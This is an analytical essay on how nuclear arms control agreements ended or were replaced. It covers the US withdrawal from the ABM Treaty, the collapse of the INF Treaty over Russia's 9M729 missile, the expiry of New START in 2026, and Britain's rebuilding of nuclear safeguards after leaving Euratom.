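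The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, and he gave way on the radar. Construction stopped in October 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions, and that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October that it was "an open violation". Demolition had begun by May 1990, and the two countries signed START I in 1991.

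Several circumstances made this violation easier to resolve than most. The radar was thirty storeys high, so nobody could hide it, and it broke a rule about location that left little room for argument. American supporters of arms control, including former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, dismissed the Soviet explanation too. SDI was still a research programme, so the United States had no nationwide defence ready to deploy if it left the treaty.

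### Missile defence after the Cold War

As the Soviet Union weakened, President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI in January 1991 from stopping a massive attack to stopping small accidental or unauthorized launches. Moscow was briefly receptive. Gorbachev agreed that October to discuss limited defences, and in June 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a joint statement with Bush on a Global Protection System that might require changes to existing treaties. Three months later the Americans proposed removing most of the ABM Treaty's limits, without offering any joint work. Podvig thinks the Russians probably received this badly. Bill Clinton, who became president in 1993, dropped the broad interpretation and chose to work within the treaty.

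Clinton's administration concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted. The difficulty was deciding which defences qualified. From November 1993 the Commission discussed an American proposal to count a defence as permitted if nobody had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Russians also wanted limits on what systems could do, including a maximum interceptor speed of 3 kilometres per second. When the talks stalled, the United States declared in January 1995 that its new THAAD system complied, reversing its earlier assessment, and began testing it in April. The United States never ratified the agreements signed in 1997, which settled the rules for slower interceptors but not for faster ones.

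By then American politicians were worried that North Korea, Iran or Iraq might soon have missiles that could reach the United States. In January 1999 the administration budgeted for a national missile defence for the first time, and in March Congress made deploying one official policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Clinton planned 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop perhaps 20 missiles. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors, but not in Alaska or to defend the whole country.

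In January 2000 American negotiators gave Russia a draft amendment, published in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*. The amendment would have let each country build one such defence, with annual data exchanges and on-site inspections that the original treaty lacked. But either party could reopen negotiations on the limits from March 2001, and the Americans said they expected to need more interceptors and radars and another site.

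Russia refused, and senior Republican senators warned that the Senate would probably reject the deal too (Boese 2000, *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy*). Clinton needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which could reject an amendment modest enough for Russia to accept. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, had openly threatened withdrawal in November 1999, but this did not help, even though Helfer regards such threats as a source of bargaining power.

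Strobe Talbott, Clinton's deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, turned down an offer in June 2000 in the hope of better terms from the next American president. Talbott observes in the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business* that Putin ended up with no ABM Treaty instead. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deploying missile defenses to his successor, after the interceptor had missed its target in two of three tests.

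### The notice of December 2001

George W. Bush wanted a layered defence that could include interceptors at sea and in space, which would have required abandoning much of the treaty. His officials spent most of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to withdraw jointly. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Putin refused but said Russia had been ready to modify the treaty. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December.

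The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints President Bush's remarks and the diplomatic note that Article XV required. In the note, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now "cooperative rather than adversarial". It said its supreme interests were jeopardized because, since 1972, states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, some had shown that they were prepared to use them against the United States, and several states were developing long-range missiles. Bush, speaking three months after the September 11 attacks, said the treaty "prevents us from developing effective defenses" but did not accuse Russia of violating it.

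Most of these events were part of a decades-long trend, and the September 11 attackers had used airliners. Senator Joe Biden doubted that the threats met the clause's test, but he also doubted that a legal argument could stop the president. The clause let the withdrawing party make that judgement, and Russia did not challenge it.

The notice period did affect U.S. actions. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, had said the United States would withdraw before it violated the treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese 2002) reports that two days later officials broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, and that the Pentagon scheduled an August test of a ship-based radar against long-range targets. Before the withdrawal, the treaty might have allowed the silos as a test site, but it would not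 have allowed the radar test.

Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued on 11 June to stop the withdrawal, arguing that a treaty is part of the law of the land and that a president cannot end one without Congress, just as he cannot repeal a statute. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on 30 December without deciding that question. He held that any injury was to Congress as an institution, so individual members could not sue over it, and that ending a treaty was a political question for the other branches. Five days before the lawsuit, the House had voted 254 to 169 to set aside a resolution asking Bush to seek its approval.

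The plaintiffs did not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) notes that no court has finally settled who may end an American treaty. In practice, a president who wants to leave a treaty faces few legal obstacles at home unless Congress as a whole objects.

### Disputed consequences

Russia's response was much weaker than it had threatened. In June 2001 Putin said that START I and START II would both cease to exist if the ABM Treaty did, and officials warned that more than 30 agreements might collapse. But on 14 June 2002 Russia announced only that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the move more symbolic than substantive, because START II had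 never entered into force. Many Russian politicians had also disliked the treaty because replacing Russia's multiple-warhead missiles would have been expensive. START I stayed in force until 2009.

In May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. It did not ban missiles with multiple warheads, and it allowed both sides to store the warheads they removed from deployment.

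Defenders of the withdrawal cited this treaty as proof that no arms race would follow. In an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), Wolfowitz wrote that arsenals would fall to their lowest levels in decades. He added that the United States could now test defences at sea and develop them with its allies, both of which the ABM Treaty had prohibited. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but told Russians it did not threaten their security, a statement the White House welcomed. Events seemed to support the defenders for some years.

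Acton's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) argues that the withdrawal fuelled a new arms race. In 2018 Putin unveiled an intercontinental hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said they were a response to the end of the treaty. Russia first tested the glider in about 2004. China has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it tested a weapon that releases a glider from orbit. Acton also thinks the United States gained little. Its homeland defence had hit the target in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved several long-range missiles at once or a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the lower 48 states.

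The Russian and Chinese weapons are harder to attribute to the withdrawal than Acton suggests. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington. A glider that flew only two years after the treaty ended may well have been in development earlier, although Russian engineers could already anticipate American missile defences. China was never a party to the treaty, and its growing wealth and rivalry with the United States gave it other reasons to expand its arsenal.

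Acton also says the treaty would have allowed a defence about as good as the 44 interceptors the United States had in Alaska and California, because the country could have put up to 100 in North Dakota. Defenders of the withdrawal could reply that Article I banned any defence of the whole country, wherever the interceptors stood. If Acton is right, the interceptors already built can hardly have alarmed Moscow and Beijing. But the withdrawal also removed the limit on future defences, and Acton says both governments worry mainly about what the United States may build later.

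American plans in 2026 give them more reason to worry. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a missile defence, since named Golden Dome, against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which would include Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first stage, due in 2028, to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage with newer technology would follow by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The programme includes interceptors in space, which Article V banned. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

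The system's scale is uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system carrying out Trump's order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with more than half going on space-based interceptors. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the office assumes 7,800 interceptors, each lasting five years, and that even this system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion so far. Senate appropriators support the programme but object to its reliance on one-off funding, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Bush left the treaty to build a defence against a few missiles, but his withdrawal also removed the legal barrier to the much larger defence that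 Trump ordered.

### What decided the treaty's fate

The withdrawal clause shaped how the United States left the treaty but did not cause it to leave, since the country could have used the clause at any time from 1972. The United States gave notice, obeyed the treaty for six more months and signed a new one with Russia in the meantime, which is close to the orderly exit that Helfer describes. Stricter terms would probably have done little more than delay the withdrawal. A ten-year ban on leaving, as proposed at Reykjavik, would have run out in 1996. A three-year notice period would have ended in December 2004, a month after Bush's re-election. Even without a withdrawal clause, Bush could have argued that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union, as some members of Congress already claimed.

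Russia tried to deter withdrawal by tying other treaties to the ABM Treaty, but it threatened a penalty that Washington hardly minded and then imposed only part of it. The same method had worked against Gorbachev, who wanted a strategic arms treaty more than he wanted the radar. The United States also had no missile defence site to lose, because it had dismantled its only one decades earlier. People who favour strong penalties for withdrawal can fairly say that nobody tried their approach here. But it is doubtful that any plausible penalty would have kept Bush in the treaty, since he called defence against these missiles his highest priority.

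Verification helped save the treaty in the 1980s, when satellites exposed the radar and could confirm its demolition. It was little use in the 1990s, when the two sides could not agree on which fast interceptors the treaty allowed, and no help in 2001, when cheating was not the issue.

The sceptics' explanation fits the timing best, because Bush gave notice within a year of taking office, when no legal deadline had passed. But American interests did not dictate a single policy, since Clinton faced much the same missile threats and tried to amend the treaty rather than leave it. The text also had some influence, because the Senate used it to restrain SDI and Clinton designed his missile defence plan to preserve most of it. It is hard to judge how much the treaty held back American defences, because for most of those years the technology was not ready either.

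## The INF Treaty and New START: what inspections could and could not save

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors and did not end over cheating, so it is a weak test of whether verification makes agreements last. The INF Treaty and New START are better tests because both let each side inspect the other's missile bases. Miars and colleagues placed them among the four most strongly verified agreements in their sample. Neither is still in force, but inspections had stopped eighteen years before the INF Treaty ended and almost six years before New START did.

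### Abolishing a class of missile

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, which travelled by truck and could carry three warheads about 5,000 km. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to negotiate limits in the meantime. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and walked out of the talks in November 1983. It returned in 1985, when American missiles were already arriving in Europe, and in July 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish both countries' intermediate-range missiles worldwide.

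Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) contains the text and a history of the talks. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, nuclear or conventional, and their launchers. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft. Ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same range.

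Each side had eighteen months to destroy its missiles with ranges below 1,000 km and three years to destroy the rest. By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union gave up more because it had declared about twice as many as the United States.

### What inspectors could check

On signing, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with map coordinates, and promised to update it every six months. Inspectors then compared the lists with what they found.

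| Type of inspection | What it checked | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the numbers at declared sites matched the lists | Summer 1988 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | Until 1991 |
| Closeout | Whether a base or support site had ended all banned activity | Within 60 days of the scheduled closing date |
| Short-notice | Declared and former sites that the inspecting side chose | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
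| Portal monitoring | What left the gates of one missile factory in each country | Continuously, for up to thirteen years |

The INF Treaty allowed each side 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years, and both sides used all 60 allowed in the first three years. A team of up to ten people reached the chosen site within nine hours and stayed for no more than 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The American and Soviet team leaders both signed the report before leaving, and each country kept a copy.

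Americans watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed (The Moscow Times, 2012). The SS-25 was slightly larger and also travelled by truck, so the Americans had to be sure nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside an SS-25.

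The same problem arose at the bases, because the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to house SS-25s. The missiles sat in sealed canisters, but inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron emissions, because the SS-20's three warheads emitted a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons from both types at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. If a canister's reading at a later inspection differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open it.

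Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark SS-25 gave a reading of 100. Any canister reading between 50 and 150 passed, while an SS-20 with three warheads might read about 300 and fail. An SS-20 with a single warhead might have passed, so the inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open. If one of nine canisters at a base held an SS-20, opening one at random had an 11% chance of exposing it on a single visit and a 69% chance over ten visits. Because the instrument stayed outside the canister, it revealed little else about the warheads, which eased the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing military secrets.

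To help with satellite monitoring, either side could also, for up to three years, ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles and bring the missiles outside. The host had six hours to do so and had to leave the missiles on view until twelve hours after the request.

### Inspections with an end date

The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only thirteen years. *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001) announced that inspections would end on 31 May 2001. The inspections were meant to confirm the declared stock of missiles during the three years of destruction and for ten years afterwards. They were less suited to finding a new type of missile, which could come from an undeclared factory or test site.

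From then on, each side had to rely on satellites and other national technical means. Either could also call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had created to discuss compliance. The Commission had no independent members and could not rule against anyone, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

### The dispute over the 9M729

In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 press briefing, Coats said that Russia had probably begun secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. He said Russia tested it by using a treaty exception that allowed ground tests of cruise missiles intended for ships or aircraft, provided they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km,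 then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

American officials were slow to disclose what they knew. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which draws partly on press reports.

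| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | American officials identify Russian activity that may breach the treaty |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials begin to raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation, without naming the missile or giving evidence |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission meets without progress |
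| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the 9M729 |
| December 2017 | The Commission meets again without settling the dispute |
| November 2018 | Coats explains the two kinds of test |

Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, was the first to name the missile in public, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged for the first time that the 9M729 existed, but said it could not fly as far as 500 km. Coats said that Russia had spent five years asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. A government that relies on spies and satellites may have to expose them to prove its case. Inspectors' findings avoid this problem because the host already knows how they were obtained.

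The Americans gave Russia some details in private, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Russia refused to explain the long-range tests from the fixed launcher. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a 2019 American report that still cited Russia's secrecy and lack of explanation as important context for the violation. The public therefore had to take part of the American case on trust.

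Russia made accusations of its own, mainly about American missile defences in Romania. These used the Mk 41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships, and Russia argued that the treaty banned it on land. The United States replied that the Romanian version could not fire Tomahawks.

At a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly a banned distance, if the Americans showed that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and other NATO officials stayed away. Russia said at the display that the missile was longer than a similar permitted one because it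 had a larger warhead and guidance system.

Displaying the 9M729 could hardly have settled the dispute over its range. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Russia cited a September 2017 test in which the missile flew less than 480 km, but a short flight proves little if the missile lands with fuel left. Inspectors could have measured the tank, but they would also have needed the engine's rate of fuel use, which Russia would have had to supply or let them measure.

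### The end of the treaty, and China

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. In December the NATO allies endorsed the finding that Russia had broken the treaty, and Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave the six months' notice that the supreme-interests clause required and suspended its obligations. Russia suspended the treaty the same day. The notice period gave Russia a last chance to comply but, unlike the one for the ABM Treaty, it restrained neither side. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

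Some people think the United States really left the INF Treaty because of China, which had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China had joined. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put American missiles of this kind in Asia within months. China also helps explain why Washington gave up the treaty over a Russian violation that James Mattis, an earlier defense secretary, had said would give Russia no significant military advantage.

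The timing fits this explanation less well. China's missile force had been growing since the 1990s, and the United States spent more than five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance before it gave notice. As late as December 2017, American officials called the treaty a pillar of international security. Both probably mattered. Russia's violation gave the United States a lawful reason to leave and won over the European allies, and China's missiles made American officials less willing to keep searching for a compromise.

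Russia had the same complaint about its neighbours. In 2007 its officials said openly that the treaty bound Russia and the United States while countries near Russia built the missiles it banned. The two governments jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. Russia could then have withdrawn on six months' notice, and on Helfer's argument it should have preferred this to cheating. According to Coats, it did not withdraw because it wanted the United States to remain bound while Russia secretly built a new force. An easy exit does little to prevent cheating by a government that benefits from its rival's restraint.

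### Missiles since 2019

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. It used a Mk 41 launcher, though the Pentagon said the system was different from the one in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint about the Romanian launcher more plausible, but it did not prove that the site had broken the treaty. In April 2024 the US Army took its new Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawks, to the Philippines, within range of China. That July, Washington and Berlin announced plans to station missiles of this range in Germany from 2026. These American weapons are conventional, and NATO said in 2019 that it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

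After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned kind in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO gave the promise little weight because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. That October, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, over twice as far as the treaty allowed.

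### New START: limits that outlasted their inspections

New START limited weapons but, unlike the INF Treaty, did not abolish any type. UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* gives the treaty's main limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty also capped the total number of deployed and non-deployed launchers at 800.

Under New START, both sides kept large arsenals, so inspectors had to count weapons instead of confirming that there were none. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identification code, so an inspector could check a particular one against the data the other side had supplied. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. If the host said an object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron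 detector. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes the first use in Russia of a new American model. The two governments also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

In March 2020 both sides paused inspections because of COVID-19. The United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its own inspectors out. In a podcast that November, *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein (2022) discussed how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

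Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February 2023. He complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help while the United States was asking to inspect such sites. This fear of exposure, which Coe and Vaynman describe, was at least plausible. But American inspectors had visited these bases for years, and Russia also hoped to use the treaty to pressure Washington over Ukraine. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that by late March Russia had also stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces.

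Russia still promised to stay within the limits. American officials later judged that it had not gone far above them in 2023, but said they could no longer confirm that it had stayed under 1,550 warheads. The limits therefore probably held, at least roughly, without inspections. This supports the sceptics, who would say that neither side wanted to pay for a larger force at the time. But the uncertainty grew with each year without inspectors, and three years is a short test, because building new missiles and submarines takes much longer.

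New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might add them faster.

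Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed Russia for making New START unworkable by suspending it, but also said any future agreement had to include China. He put the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. American officials also objected that the treaty had not covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which it has many more than the United States. China refused to negotiate, saying the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first.

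### The position in December 2026

No treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces, and neither country inspects the other's missiles. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament in February that Russia would keep to the New START limits as long as the United States did. Later that month a State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding to keep them, according to *No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

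Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. That may make talks slightly more likely, but Trump said the same day that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own.

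Some older arrangements for avoiding accidents do not depend on New START. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other before testing long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so despite suspending New START. These notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they do not limit either side's weapons.

### What longer inspections might have changed

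Simply extending the INF inspections beyond 2001 would probably not have exposed the 9M729. Portal monitoring applied only to factories that assembled ballistic missiles resembling banned ones, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile. Short-notice inspections excluded missile factories and covered only sites the parties had declared. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START I, which provides a partial test. During those years Russia developed the 9M729 and, according to the United States, began testing it, but the monitors could not have detected this from the factory gates.

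The United States had identified the problem by 2008 without inspectors, but it lacked proof it could show to others. A right to visit any suspected site at short notice might have supplied that proof. Russia would have had to let inspectors examine the missile or refuse, and a refusal would have helped persuade the European allies, who took more than four years to endorse the American finding. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains such a right, but no state has used it, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

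Even when faced with proof, Russia would have found it much harder to back down than the Soviet Union did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. To prevent cheating, the INF Treaty treated every mobile launcher of a given type as banned if one had fired a banned missile. Some analysts thought that Russia had tested the 9M729 from an ordinary Iskander launcher, which its army uses for permitted short-range missiles. If they were right, admitting the violation could have meant destroying all of the army's Iskander launchers as well as a few battalions of new missiles.

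Inspections might have done more by deterring Russia from starting work on the missile. The inspectors' departure is one possible cause of that work, which began only a few years later. Other possible causes from the same years are the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, NATO's expansion to Russia's borders and Russia's growing worry about its neighbours' missiles. To deter this violation, permanent inspections would have had to cover cruise missiles and test sites, and the Soviet and American negotiators had agreed to far less.

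New START's inspections were designed to last as long as the treaty, but they could not survive a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. If they had continued, Rubio would have lost one of his arguments for letting the limits expire, and a successor treaty would have been easier to negotiate because both governments would have had current data. Continued inspections would not have answered his objection about China, whose missiles American and Russian inspectors had never had the right to count.

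## Britain's exit from Euratom: replacing what the treaty did

Euratom does work that a country still needs after leaving, whereas the United States had nothing to replace when it left the ABM and INF treaties. Someone has to track Britain's plutonium and uranium whether or not Britain is a member, and several countries will not sell nuclear goods to a buyer that has no system for tracking nuclear material. Britain therefore had to replace most of Euratom's functions by the end of 2020, when Euratom's rules stopped applying to it.

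### What Euratom did for Britain

Britain joined Euratom on 1 January 1973, the day it joined the European Communities that became the EU. Euratom has its own treaty but shares the EU's institutions, so the European Commission inspects nuclear sites and the Court of Justice enforces the rules.

Operators of civil nuclear sites in Britain told the Commission what material they held and moved, and its inspectors checked the reports. The inspectors had a lot to check because Britain has reprocessing and enrichment plants as well as power stations. In 2014 the Commission spent over a quarter of its safeguards time across Europe on British sites, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2017).

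The IAEA did much less in Britain than Euratom did. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so it has no duty to accept the agency's inspectors. It volunteered to admit them to its civil sites under an agreement with the agency and Euratom. The agency chose to inspect only some of these sites because it prefers to spend its limited budget on countries without nuclear weapons.

Euratom also legally owned the special fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, in its members' civil industries. This made little practical difference to companies, which had an unlimited right to use and consume fuel they had lawfully acquired. But somebody had to take over ownership when Britain left.

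Britain's nuclear trade depended on Euratom's agreements with other countries. An official told a House of Lords committee that American law forbids nuclear cooperation with a country that has no safeguards arrangement, and that Japan, Australia and Canada refuse it as a matter of policy (Select Committee on the European Union, *The Office for Nuclear Regulation's Brexit preparedness*, 2018). Inside Europe, the Euratom Supply Agency co-signed contracts for nuclear material.

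Euratom also paid for fusion research, including most of the running costs of the Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham in Oxfordshire. JET was a doughnut-shaped machine that heated hydrogen until its nuclei fused. Membership also gave Britain a part in the ITER fusion reactor through Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's contribution.

### Why leaving the EU meant leaving Euratom

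The Euratom treaty has no end date, but since 2009 its Article 106a has let members leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which allows two years to negotiate terms. On 29 March 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice under these articles that Britain would leave both the EU and Euratom.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Britain had to leave Euratom when it left the EU. The government called the two organisations "uniquely legally joined", according to the House of Commons Library. In a white paper of February 2017, it pointed out that Euratom uses the EU's institutions and that references to the EU in British law include Euratom, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brexit Has Nuclear Consequences for UK*.

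The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills concluded that the government had no legal duty to leave Euratom. It noted that the intention to leave appeared only in the explanatory notes to the act authorising May to give notice, and not explicitly in the act itself. The firm also wrote, mistakenly, that the notice did not refer to Article 106a. The research paper *BREXATOM* (2019) records that the notice invoked that article. No court settled whether the government had a legal duty to leave.

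Staying in Euratom would have been awkward even if the law allowed it. Outside the EU, Britain would have had no commissioner, judge or members of the European Parliament, so the other members would probably have had to amend the treaty. The Institute for Government noted that membership also crossed two of the government's red lines for the negotiations, because it involved the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice and free movement for nuclear specialists.

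The energy minister Jesse Norman called the withdrawal a "regrettable necessity". Britain did not object to what Euratom did. It left because the government had tied Euratom to the European Union, which voters had chosen to leave. This complicates the sceptics' view that states stay in agreements that serve their interests. Britain had an interest in staying for nuclear purposes, but other interests outweighed it.

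Britain could not simply hire Euratom's inspectors after leaving. NucNet reported that they had only ever worked in EU member states. Switzerland and Ukraine had association agreements with Euratom, but these covered research and training, not safeguards.

### Rebuilding before the deadline

| What Euratom provided | What replaced it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and accounting of civil nuclear material | A national regime at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), under the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 | Act passed June 2018; regime began 31 December 2020 |
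| Safeguards agreements with the IAEA that included Euratom | Two agreements between Britain and the IAEA alone | Signed June 2018; in force 31 December 2020 |
| Trade agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada | A British agreement with each country | Signed May to November 2018 |
| Trade with Japan | Britain's own 1998 agreement, with diplomatic notes on how it would work after the exit | Notes signed February 2019 |
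| Trade and cooperation within Euratom | An agreement between Britain and Euratom | Signed December 2020 |
| Legal ownership of fissile material | Transfer of title under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty that set the terms of Britain's exit | End of 2020 |

The ONR already regulated the safety and security of British nuclear sites, but it started work on safeguards late. Mina Golshan, who led the project, told the Lords committee that the ONR had done no planning before the referendum of June 2016, because it was not yet clear that leaving the EU would also mean leaving Euratom. By March 2018 the ONR had recruited 13 safeguards officers, just over half the number it needed, according to Utility Week.

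Sky News then reported on a leaked register that rated several of the project's risks "red". The ONR had missed its deadline for buying the computer system that would track nuclear material. Golshan told the committee in July 2018 that the ONR had since bought one from an experienced supplier, and her colleague Paul Dicks said that no red risks remained. If the system failed, staff would do the calculations by hand.

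The government also lowered its target for the day Britain left. It had promised to match Euratom's standards by then, but later promised only to meet Britain's obligations to the IAEA by March 2019 and to match Euratom by the end of 2020. Euratom's standards are harder to meet because its regime covers more sites.

To guard against a gap, the House of Lords voted to make the government ask for Euratom's arrangements to continue if replacement agreements were not ready 28 days before the exit. The government substituted a weaker version. According to Viscount Hanworth, it required the minister to ask unless he believed the agreements would eventually be signed.

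The ONR met the lower target. From January 2019 it processed operators' reports in parallel with Euratom for three months and produced the declarations Britain would have to send to the IAEA. In February the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's progress on the UK's exit* (2019) counted 16 safeguards officers in post, who were still training as inspectors, and four nuclear material accountants.

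Hospitals worried about the supply of radioactive isotopes used in diagnosis and treatment, many of which Britain imports. The government said that leaving Euratom would not affect Britain's ability to import them. But leaving the EU without a deal could have delayed them at the border, and they decay too quickly to stockpile, so the government asked suppliers to arrange air freight.

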